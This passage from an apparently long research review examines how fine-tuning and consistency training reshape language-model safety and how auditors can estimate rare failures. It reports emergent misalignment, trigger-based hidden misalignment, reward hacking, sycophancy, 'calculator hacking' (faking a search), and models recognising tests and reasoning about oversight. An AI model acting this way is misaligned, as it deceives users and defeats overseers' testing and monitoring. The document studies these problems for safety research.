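Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama models and saved three versions of each along the way. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower training loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But the later versions had already passed through the earlier states, so returning to them might be easier regardless of what the model had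 learned in pre-training.

In the second, they trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster, and ended up less safe than the others. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. In further tests, the initial fall was faster in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

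This is weaker evidence for a return to the base model than it first appears. The unsafe answers pushed the models towards unsafe behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how their behaviour would have changed without that push. A simple return to the base model would also make all the versions behave alike, so it wouldn't explain why those with the most safety training ended up worst.

Harmless data provide a better test. In the 2026 experiment by Bach and colleagues, training on the examples with the largest gradients moved both models' predictions closer to the base model than training on moderate examples did. The Qwen model ended up closer to its base model (a KL divergence of 0.14) than to its original chat version (0.25). The Llama model remained much closer to its chat version (0.14) than to its base model (0.51). There seems to be a pull in the direction Ji and colleagues predict,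 but the Llama model did not return all the way to its base model.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour largely intact but shifts it to less influential parts of the model. The paper compares the training loss on harmful material before and after harmless fine-tuning. The two sets of losses had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 across six models, compared with 0.55 or lower for ordinary material. However, a correlation is unaffected by any change that applies equally to every item, so a model could become more willing to produce all the harmful material and still have a correlation near 1.

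The researchers then used harmful examples to train the models away from harmful answers, while limiting any loss of performance on ordinary tasks. This reduced harmful answers to between 0 and 3 percent in three models. The result shows that safe behaviour can be recovered, but the method may have taught the models new caution as well as uncovering the caution they had already learned.

### Narrow training that changes the whole character

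Further training can also change a model's character while leaving many of its refusals in place. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected.

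The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. About 20 percent were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans and suggestions to commit crimes. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. For a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. They call this effect emergent misalignment. Because they selected the questions, these rates do not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

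Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly misaligned either. The models trained on unrequested insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intention in the training examples as well as the content of its answers.

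Misalignment caused by further training can be easy to miss because it may appear only with certain prompts. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using data that often included numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model gave misaligned answers more often when a question's format more closely resembled the training data. The researchers also trained models that became misaligned only when a message contained a particular trigger. These models closely resemble hidden variation in biology, except that here the training created or strengthened the hidden tendency.

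### A persona or an erosion of safety?

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes the effect to a misaligned persona. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model underlying GPT-4o to separate its activations into features that people can often interpret. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. The one that stood out responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

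Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well in one trained on bad legal information. So the feature helps cause the behaviour but is probably not the only cause. The result fits the persona selection model well, because fine-tuning seems to bring out a character that the base model had already learned to imitate.

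*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety alignment. Erosion probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no post-training to erode.

### How quickly the change happens, and how easily it reverses

Betley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on either secure or insecure code and tested it every ten steps. For roughly the first 40 steps, the probabilities of misaligned answers changed in similar ways with both kinds of code. After that, the log probabilities rose steadily with insecure code and levelled off or fell with secure code. The model trained on insecure code had started to write more of it before this point and kept getting better at it afterwards, so stopping early would not reliably give a developer the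 narrow skill without the misalignment.

These curves show a gradual change rather than a sudden switch to another character. But a steady rise in log-probability can lead to a late surge in how often the behaviour appears, as it can when examples accumulate in a context. This model gave misaligned answers in less than a tenth of cases, so it may never have reached that surge.

In OpenAI's tests, misalignment caused by training on insecure code was easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to 0 percent. The insecure code dataset had 6,000 examples, but fewer might have been enough to cause the misalignment. Elasticity could explain the recovery if the model's earlier post-training has a stronger effect on its behaviour than the insecure code does.

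A score of 0 percent on a set of questions doesn't prove that a model is back to its original state. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, report that repeated rounds of misaligning and realigning leave residual effects, and that resistance varies between models. Preventing misalignment may be safer than repairing it. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75 percent of the training examples, so a modest share of good examples may be enough to prevent it.

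### Teaching safety during pre-training

If behaviour from pre-training is harder to change, developers could teach safety at that stage. Maini and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that it made models much more robust to later fine-tuning on harmless data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the timing within pre-training matters.

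The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Some versions also learned to predict a special tag in harmful text. They introduced this material at the start, after 20 percent of training or after 60 percent, with only safe text before that point. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout. All the models then went through the same post-training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics.

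With ordinary sampling, the models given the safety material after 20 or 60 percent of pre-training were generally the safest before the mathematics training, and the 20 percent model was the safest after it. Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe, so removing harmful text does not by itself teach a model how to respond to a harmful request.

When the software used the special tag to discard continuations that seemed likely to become harmful, the best timing in the standard tests changed to starting at the beginning, probably because the model had more practice at recognizing harmful text. Against jailbreaks optimized for each model, a delayed start worked better with this filtering, and timing made no noticeable difference without it.

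An earlier start means more safety material, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain why the model that started safety training 20 percent of the way through outperformed the one that started at the beginning. This result also counts against the simplest version of elasticity, in which the larger dataset always has more influence on behaviour. The study used small models and harmless fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether early safety training would withstand a deliberate attempt to remove it.

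### Does post-training add resistance?

If post-training canalizes behaviour, a post-trained model should change less than its base model when both are trained on the same new data. Two experiments suggest that this sometimes happens. Betley and colleagues trained the base and post-trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, and the base version gave misaligned answers more often. They advise caution about the size of the difference, because they had to place the questions inside a programming task and some answers counted as both insecure code and misalignment. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward versions of its o3-mini model for incorrect answers, and misalignment was stronger in the version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests than in the one that had.

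This protection is limited, and it may not improve as models grow. Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both report that larger models have wider basins under random shifts. Yet in tests by Ji and colleagues, larger models lost their safety training faster, and most model families tested for emergent misalignment show more of it at larger sizes. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, including bad ones.

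On current evidence, post-trained behaviour is canalized against random changes to the weights and perhaps slightly against some kinds of bad training. It is not canalized against training that targets it directly, since ten examples can undo most of a model's refusals. Refusal is also a poor behaviour for comparing the base and post-trained versions of a model, because the base version refuses little to begin with. A better experiment would choose a behaviour that both versions share and count how many new training examples each needs before the log-odds of that behaviour shift by the same amount.

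## Whether narrow behaviour is easier to predict and audit

Post-trained models keep to their usual behaviour under many ordinary disturbances, although a good jailbreak or ten harmful training examples can change it. This partial stability could help people test and monitor models. If a model answers in much the same way each time, a few samples should be enough to describe its behaviour, and its behaviour in tests should be a good guide to its behaviour in use. Unusual behaviour should also be easy to notice. Researchers rarely put the argument this way, because it comes from applying the canalization analogy to auditing, but several recent studies are relevant to it.

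### Measuring the rule and the exceptions

An auditor does need fewer samples to measure a uniform behaviour. Estimating a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95 percent confidence, takes about

*n* = 3.84 *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

answers. If a model refuses a type of request half the time, measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 answers. If it refuses 99 percent of the time, about 380 are enough.

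But safety usually depends on the other 1 percent. By the same formula, estimating the failure rate to within half its value takes about 1,500 answers if the model fails 1 percent of the time and about 150,000 if it fails once in 10,000. So as a model becomes more uniform, an auditor needs fewer answers to measure its usual behaviour but more to measure how often it departs from it.

### What a clean test record shows

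An auditor may not need the exact failure rate, only good evidence that it is low. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

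After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.1 percent. For a product with ten million uses a day, that would mean 10,000 failures a day. Showing that the product fails at most once a day would take 30 million clean tests. The true rate may be far below 0.1 percent, but the 3,000 tests alone can't show that.

This calculation does not depend on how varied the answers are. To get a tighter limit for a narrow model, the auditor has to assume that the model behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones, which is in doubt.

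The trials also have to be independent samples of real use, and repeated answers to one prompt are not. Survey statisticians handle a similar problem by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of answers per prompt, and *ρ* is the correlation between failures among answers to the same prompt. Suppose an auditor repeats ten prompts 300 times each, collecting 3,000 answers. If the answers to each prompt either all fail or all pass, *ρ* is 1 and the 3,000 answers count as only ten trials. The limit is then 26 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If *ρ* is 0.1, the answers count as about 97 trials. With 3,000 different prompts and one answer to each, they count as 3,000 trials whatever *ρ* is. So an auditor learns least from repeating prompts when the model is most consistent on each prompt.

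### Repeating and rewording harmful requests

Real models are not perfectly consistent, so repeating a request can reveal behaviour that a single answer misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When the software always picked the most probable token, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

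A judge model labelled these answers, and there are so many that even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have at least one false alarm. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate, because one false alarm in 50,000 answers would explain all of Olmo's 17.9 percent. Unless the judge is much less accurate with Llama's answers, most of Llama's increase is probably real.

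Rewording a request can reveal more than repeating it, with far fewer answers. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to turn them into jailbreaks. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance with the worst rewrite. Asking the original question 3,000 times would have about a 0.3 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, while asking each of the 25 rewrites once would have at least a 19 percent chance.

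Auditors with access to a model's weights can also measure rare answers without waiting for them to appear. Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations so that harmful answers become more common, then correct for the steering:

estimated probability = average of *h* × *p*/*q*

For each sampled answer, *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, *p* is its probability under the original model, and *q* is its probability under the steered model. If steering makes a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It is a good answer to the concern that a narrow model's exceptions are too rare to measure, although the method still needs a judge that can recognize them.

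### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Counting failures also wastes information, because two prompts that both get a safe answer can differ greatly in how close they came to a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that difference to predict the worst case among many more prompts than they test. They first measure the probability *p* that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

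*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fit a straight line and extend it. The line implies that −log *p* for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.01 percent chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. Then −log *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Extending the line, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would have a 2.1 percent chance and the riskiest of a million a 5.4 percent chance.

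Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of how likely two Claude models and their base models were to explain how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of such an explanation among 90,000 prompts, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time.

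For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The bell curve's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, and their average error was larger than the line's. A bell curve may just be the wrong shape for these scores, but the result still suggests that a model's typical behaviour can be a poor guide to its extremes.

The test prompts and the larger sets came from the same source, so the experiments included no distribution shift. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts labelled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

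Forecasts can be too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If that kind makes up one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, and the fitted line will describe only the other kinds. A better forecasting method can't solve this if the model's behaviour on common prompts is little help in predicting its behaviour on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst cases in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Training reduced the average squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version of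 the training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

An early version of the password experiment left out the rule that stops training from raising a prompt's risk. The squared error in predicting failures fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The model's failures became easier to predict while the model became less safe, so predictability and safety are separate properties. Predictability is also separate from uniformity, because it depends on how regularly risk rises among the worst prompts, not on how similar the ordinary answers are.

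### Whether tests resemble use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made their tests as much like real use as they could. They work at OpenAI, so they could take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted the same kinds in real conversations after the model's release.

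Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. (This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material.)

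However, for GPT-5.4 the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. This gives the argument from predictability some support, because many behaviours barely changed between models. But the rates were not very steady within a single release. For a typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

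The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. So even when a test uses realistic conversations, small technical differences from the real product can make its forecasts much less accurate.

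Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services that may have changed. To replay coding sessions inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the software tools' responses. Without extra information, the simulated sessions fooled a detector model 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code, and records of earlier tool use, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, almost exactly the 50 percent expected if the detector were guessing.

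Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. In two groups of alignment tests, 62 and 76 percent of its answers involved reasoning about how it was being overseen, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. A model that behaved differently in tests and in use would resemble model B, the number picker whose answer depends on the wording. It could be very consistent within each setting, and more tests of the same kind would make an auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. Replays reduce this risk because they triggered such signs of awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

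Even a perfect replay can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

Auditors outside OpenAI don't have its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of older conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that 95 percent of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

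### Whether departures stand out

Narrowness could help most with monitoring. Suppose a model gives ten million answers a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful one. If the monitor also flags 1 percent of the harmless answers, reviewers will get about 100,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1 percent of the flagged answers will be harmful. If a narrower model's harmless answers were easier to recognize, and the false alarm rate fell to 0.01 percent, about half the flagged answers would be harmful. There seems to be no direct test of whether narrower models are easier to monitor in this way.

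The benefit also depends on harmful answers being unusual. Calculator hacking, for example, looks like an ordinary answer based on a search. If a model habitually agrees with its users, a monitor that looks for unusual answers would flag the rare honest disagreement and miss the flattery. A behaviour that builds up over a long conversation may also stay too rare to notice until shortly before it becomes common.

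Jones and colleagues suggest a different kind of monitoring, in which a developer would track the highest probability that any incoming prompt produces a particular unwanted behaviour, and use it to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The developer could update the forecast as people's prompts change. This would work even for harmful answers that look normal, but someone has to specify the behaviour first.

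### The dispute over lost entropy

Base models are predictable in a different sense, because people know what they imitate. In January 2023, people discussed whether post-training gives up something valuable here, in an exchange under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, writes in the post that RLHF is probably not less safe than imitation for equally useful models, but that the question is complicated and needs experiments.

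A commenter called Jozdien disagreed. A base model approximates the text that people write, so Jozdien expected its output to be about as safe as what normally happens in the world. In Jozdien's view, RLHF removes this assurance. Training a model to be more polite, for instance, makes it predict a world like ours "but nicer", which could change its other behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee.

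Christiano replied that the loss of entropy was "clearly true and intentional". He said people who find it useful to predict web text can still use a base model, but that this is probably not a good way to get things done. He added that nearly all the differences Jozdien described also came from SFT, and he could not see what safety property a model loses by predicting human demonstrators instead of the internet. He accepted that imitation has one simple advantage, since an imitator won't deliberately do anything its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model trained on rewards may find harmful ways to earn them.

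Jozdien agreed that the concern also applied to SFT, and expressed little confidence in it. Another commenter argued that a pure predictor can simulate someone with harmful goals without having any itself, while fine-tuning can build goals into the model. Sam Marks doubted that RLHF makes a model's characters more goal-directed than other methods do, because any method that selects useful answers will tend to favour goal-directed ones.

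The two sides were partly talking about different things. Christiano defended the reduced spread of answers, while Jozdien mainly worried about shifts in what the model treats as normal. Post-training seems to cause both. Emergent misalignment is the kind of unforeseen change that Jozdien feared, although it is not specific to RLHF. But the misaligned persona that OpenAI found was already present in a base model. A model that imitates ordinary text also imitates the villains in it, and knowing this doesn't tell an auditor which author the model will imitate next. Imitation therefore seems less safe than Jozdien suggested.

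### Training a model to agree with itself

Some developers train directly for uniformity. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or wordings, usually guided by its own output rather than human-written answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how this training affects a model that already has a fault.

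They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 versions, each with one of four faults. Some versions exploited loopholes in how a task was scored (reward hacking), and some had emergent misalignment. Others relied on irrelevant cues, such as whether a restaurant review mentioned the ambience. The rest were sycophantic and confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

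They then applied seven consistency training methods. Five produce new training answers, for example by choosing the most confident of three attempts or asking the model to improve its own draft. The other two use pairs of prompts in which one prompt contains a misleading cue, such as the user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to answer both prompts the same way, and activation consistency training (ACT) makes its internal activations match on both prompts. The table shows the results, with changes in percentage points.

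| Planted fault | Runs in which the fault became less common | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Irrelevant cues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

A method that picks the highest-scoring of several answers can make a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher. Suppose 70 percent of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method picks from three. It will pick a sycophantic answer 97 percent of the time if sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones, but only 34 percent of the time if honest answers always score higher.

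In most of the experiments, though, an answer's score was only weakly related to whether it was misaligned. Training models on their own most probable answer also tended to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment. But it barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), while having models revise their drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. So choosing or revising answers seems to contribute to the rise in sycophancy, but the other effects probably come mostly from training on the model's own output.

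Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. The training answers from a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. In the canalization analogy, consistency training would deepen whichever valley the model already returns to most reliably. This reading is plausible, but comparing two models doesn't directly measure how stable a fault is within one of them.

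The effect of consistency training also depends on the model it starts from. In tests with Llama 3.1, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models but lowered it by only 0.2 points in post-trained versions. Earlier researchers had used ACT and BCT successfully against sycophancy in ordinary chat models. Africa and Mani explain that those models usually answered honestly when prompts lacked the misleading cue, so consistency training spread the honest answers to the other prompts. In the faulty models, it could spread the sycophantic answers instead. Results may also change with scale, because consistency training made reward hacking more common in a few runs with 70-billion-parameter models.

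Other behaviour could get worse even when the planted fault became less common, and an auditor who checked only for that fault would miss this. On a test of harmful requests, the average harmful-compliance score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs.

An auditor can easily find a fault that is common and uniform. If a model flatters users in 70 percent of its answers, three varied prompts have a 97 percent chance of revealing it. It is less clear whether the fault also becomes harder to remove. The study's title refers to entrenchment, but its main results show how common each fault became, not how much further training it would take to correct. Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to look for new problems afterwards. That seems sensible even if the fault is easy to remove, because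 after consistency training the model will no longer give the conflicting answers that would reveal the problem.

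## Whether narrowing makes models fragile

A narrow range of behaviour makes a model's usual answers cheap to measure, but it could also make its failures worse. The canalization analogy suggests an argument with three premises:

1. Training buffers a model against the disturbances that its developers expect.
2. The buffering hides unwanted tendencies but does not remove them.
3. An unexpected disturbance releases those tendencies all at once.

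If so, the more canalized a model is, the worse its surprises should be.

The premise about hidden tendencies has the best support. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety tuning as moving probability from unsafe answers to safe ones. A small chance of an unsafe answer remains, and more varied sampling can raise it. Chat models also seem to be buffered against expected disturbances, since most refuse plainly harmful requests. This buffering is patchy when the wording changes.

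The premise about sudden release is weaker. A smooth change in log-odds can produce a jump in harmful answers, and in the belief formula a stronger prior delays the jump without making it steeper. A disturbance can also exploit something that training added. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that Llama 2 chat models did well on ordinary inputs but were generally more vulnerable than their base models to adversarial ones. It attributes this to their training to follow instructions, because they also followed the attacker's instructions. These models are old, but the result shows that training can make a model more fragile without any hidden tendency being released.

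The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because they could hold equally for a lightly trained model and a heavily trained one without the heavily trained one failing any worse. In flies, stronger buffering can lead to larger unexpected changes because it hides mutations from selection, which lets them accumulate. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot may be that new faults build up during further training because the developer sees only clean answers and never corrects them. That seems plausible, but it depends on how the developer tests the model as well as on how canalized the model is.

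### Forests with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* is a well-known source, outside biology, for the idea that robustness brings fragility. They argue that systems tuned to perform well under expected shocks become very sensitive to unexpected shocks and to small design flaws.

Their example is a forest on a grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square and burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards. If someone plants trees at random, the yield rises with density up to a critical point. Beyond that, most trees are connected, and one spark can destroy much of the forest. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, a simple method that added each tree where it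 raised the yield most reached yields above 0.9.

The planner puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken patches where they are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best patch size. On a flat surface, where *p* is the local chance of a spark, it is

patch area ∝ *p*^(−2/3)

If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in the north of the forest than in the south, the northern patches should be 100 times as large. This layout works well until the sparks move north. The typical fire is then 100 times the size of the southern fires the planner was used to. A single tree in a firebreak can also let a fire into the next patch. Small changes hardly affect a randomly planted forest, but its fires are larger on average to begin with.

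In the analogy with language models, prompts are the sparks and safety examples are the firebreaks. A developer with a limited number of examples would use most of them on common kinds of request, leaving large gaps elsewhere. That could explain how a model can refuse nearly every plain harmful request and still fail against a simple template. But the analogy is weak evidence, since Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any particular system, even a forest. It also doesn't cover hidden tendencies, because the trees in the large patches are as visible as the rest.

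Newman and colleagues also showed that the largest fires can be made much rarer with little loss of average yield. They replaced the planner's goal of maximizing average yield with one that penalizes large losses more heavily. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with a moderate penalty and to 0.888 with a stronger one. They also expect shifted sparks and broken firebreaks to do less damage in such a forest, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. Carlson and Doyle similarly note that engineers often give up some peak performance to gain a margin of safety. For a chatbot, this might mean training on rare kinds of attack more than their frequency justifies and accepting slightly less helpful answers.

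*Gene networks accelerate evolution by fitness landscape learning* (Reinitz, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model that is a closer biological parallel. In a fixed environment, gene networks that learn what has worked before adapt faster and become more robust to mutation. They also run a risk, because what they learn can be wrong.

### Too canalized, or not canalized enough?

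Abrupt failures have two rival explanations, which imply different remedies. The narrow-valley explanation is that training has canalized behaviour too much, so the model resists familiar pushes but goes badly wrong once something overcomes that resistance. The shallow-groove explanation is that training has canalized behaviour too little. The base model is almost unchanged underneath, so a modest push can dislodge the trained behaviour if it is in the right direction.

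A simple formula shows where they disagree. Suppose that

log-odds of refusing = *L* − *kd*

where *L* is the lead that refusal has on a plain request, *d* is the strength of an unfamiliar attack and *k* is the model's sensitivity to such attacks. Start with *L* = 4, *k* = 1 and *d* = 3. The model refuses plain requests 98 percent of the time and the attack 73 percent of the time. More safety training then raises *L* to 6, so the model refuses 99.8 percent of plain requests. If the shallow-groove explanation is right, *k* stays at 1 and refusals under attack rise to 95 percent. If the narrow-valley explanation is right, the training also makes the model more sensitive to what it has not met. With *k* at 2.5, refusals under attack fall to 18 percent.

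Results on plain requests therefore cannot distinguish the explanations, so it is more useful to compare how well unfamiliar attacks work before and after the extra training. The table applies this reasoning to four changes a developer might make, and its predictions come from the analogy.

| Change | Narrow valley | Shallow groove | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper safety training | Unfamiliar attacks work better | All attacks work less well | Partly, mostly on known attacks |
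| More redundant refusal | Holds longer, then fails more completely | Disabling one feature is no longer enough | Yes, in small models |
| Earlier safety training | More rigid, with worse surprises | Refusal survives later training better | Yes for later training, hardly for surprises |
| More varied answers | Fewer abrupt failures | No benefit unless the groove also gets deeper | Not separately |

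*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) measured how far safety training had moved each model's predictions on malicious requests from those of an unaligned model. The models that had moved further were better at refusing after an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer. With the paper's most robust method, refusals of harmless requests also fell during training. These results support the explanation that models are fragile because safety training changes them too shallowly. However, supplying the start of an answer is a well-known attack, so the results are weaker evidence about how models handle situations nobody anticipated.

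The evidence on redundancy is more direct. Coalson and Hong's redundant training cut the success of jailbreaks by more than 90 percent in every model, even though the training did not include those jailbreaks. If firmer refusal made models more sensitive to unfamiliar attacks, the jailbreaks should have worked better after the training.

The earlier experiments on safety training during pre-training found that it can help refusal survive fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one of which saw safety data near the end of pre-training while the other saw ordinary web text. After the same SFT, the safety version was not consistently better at refusing, but after DPO it had lost less of its refusal on all three benchmarks. In a check on Pythia, another model family, the safety version refused 69.1 percent of harmful requests after DPO, compared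 with 59.0 percent for the web version. The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. So two models can refuse about equally often and still differ in how well their refusal survives further training, as one would expect if that depends partly on what they learned before post-training.

These results favour the shallow-groove explanation for refusal, but they don't rule out narrow valleys for other behaviours. For example, some of the investment agents look too canalized, because they kept pursuing an old goal after their instructions changed.

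### Do varied refusals last longer?

If narrowness itself causes fragility, models with more varied answers should be harder to disrupt. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, although it studies further training rather than jailbreaks. It first shows how narrow refusals are. Half of one Llama 3 chat model's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1 percent of replies.

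They then trained base models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. Some versions learned stock refusals, some learned the replies a chat model would normally give, and others learned explanations of why the particular request was harmful. Finally, they trained all the versions on 10,000 more ordinary requests. The table shows the share of harmful answers on a separate test, before and after this last step.

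| Base model | Stock refusals | Usual chat replies | Specific explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% |

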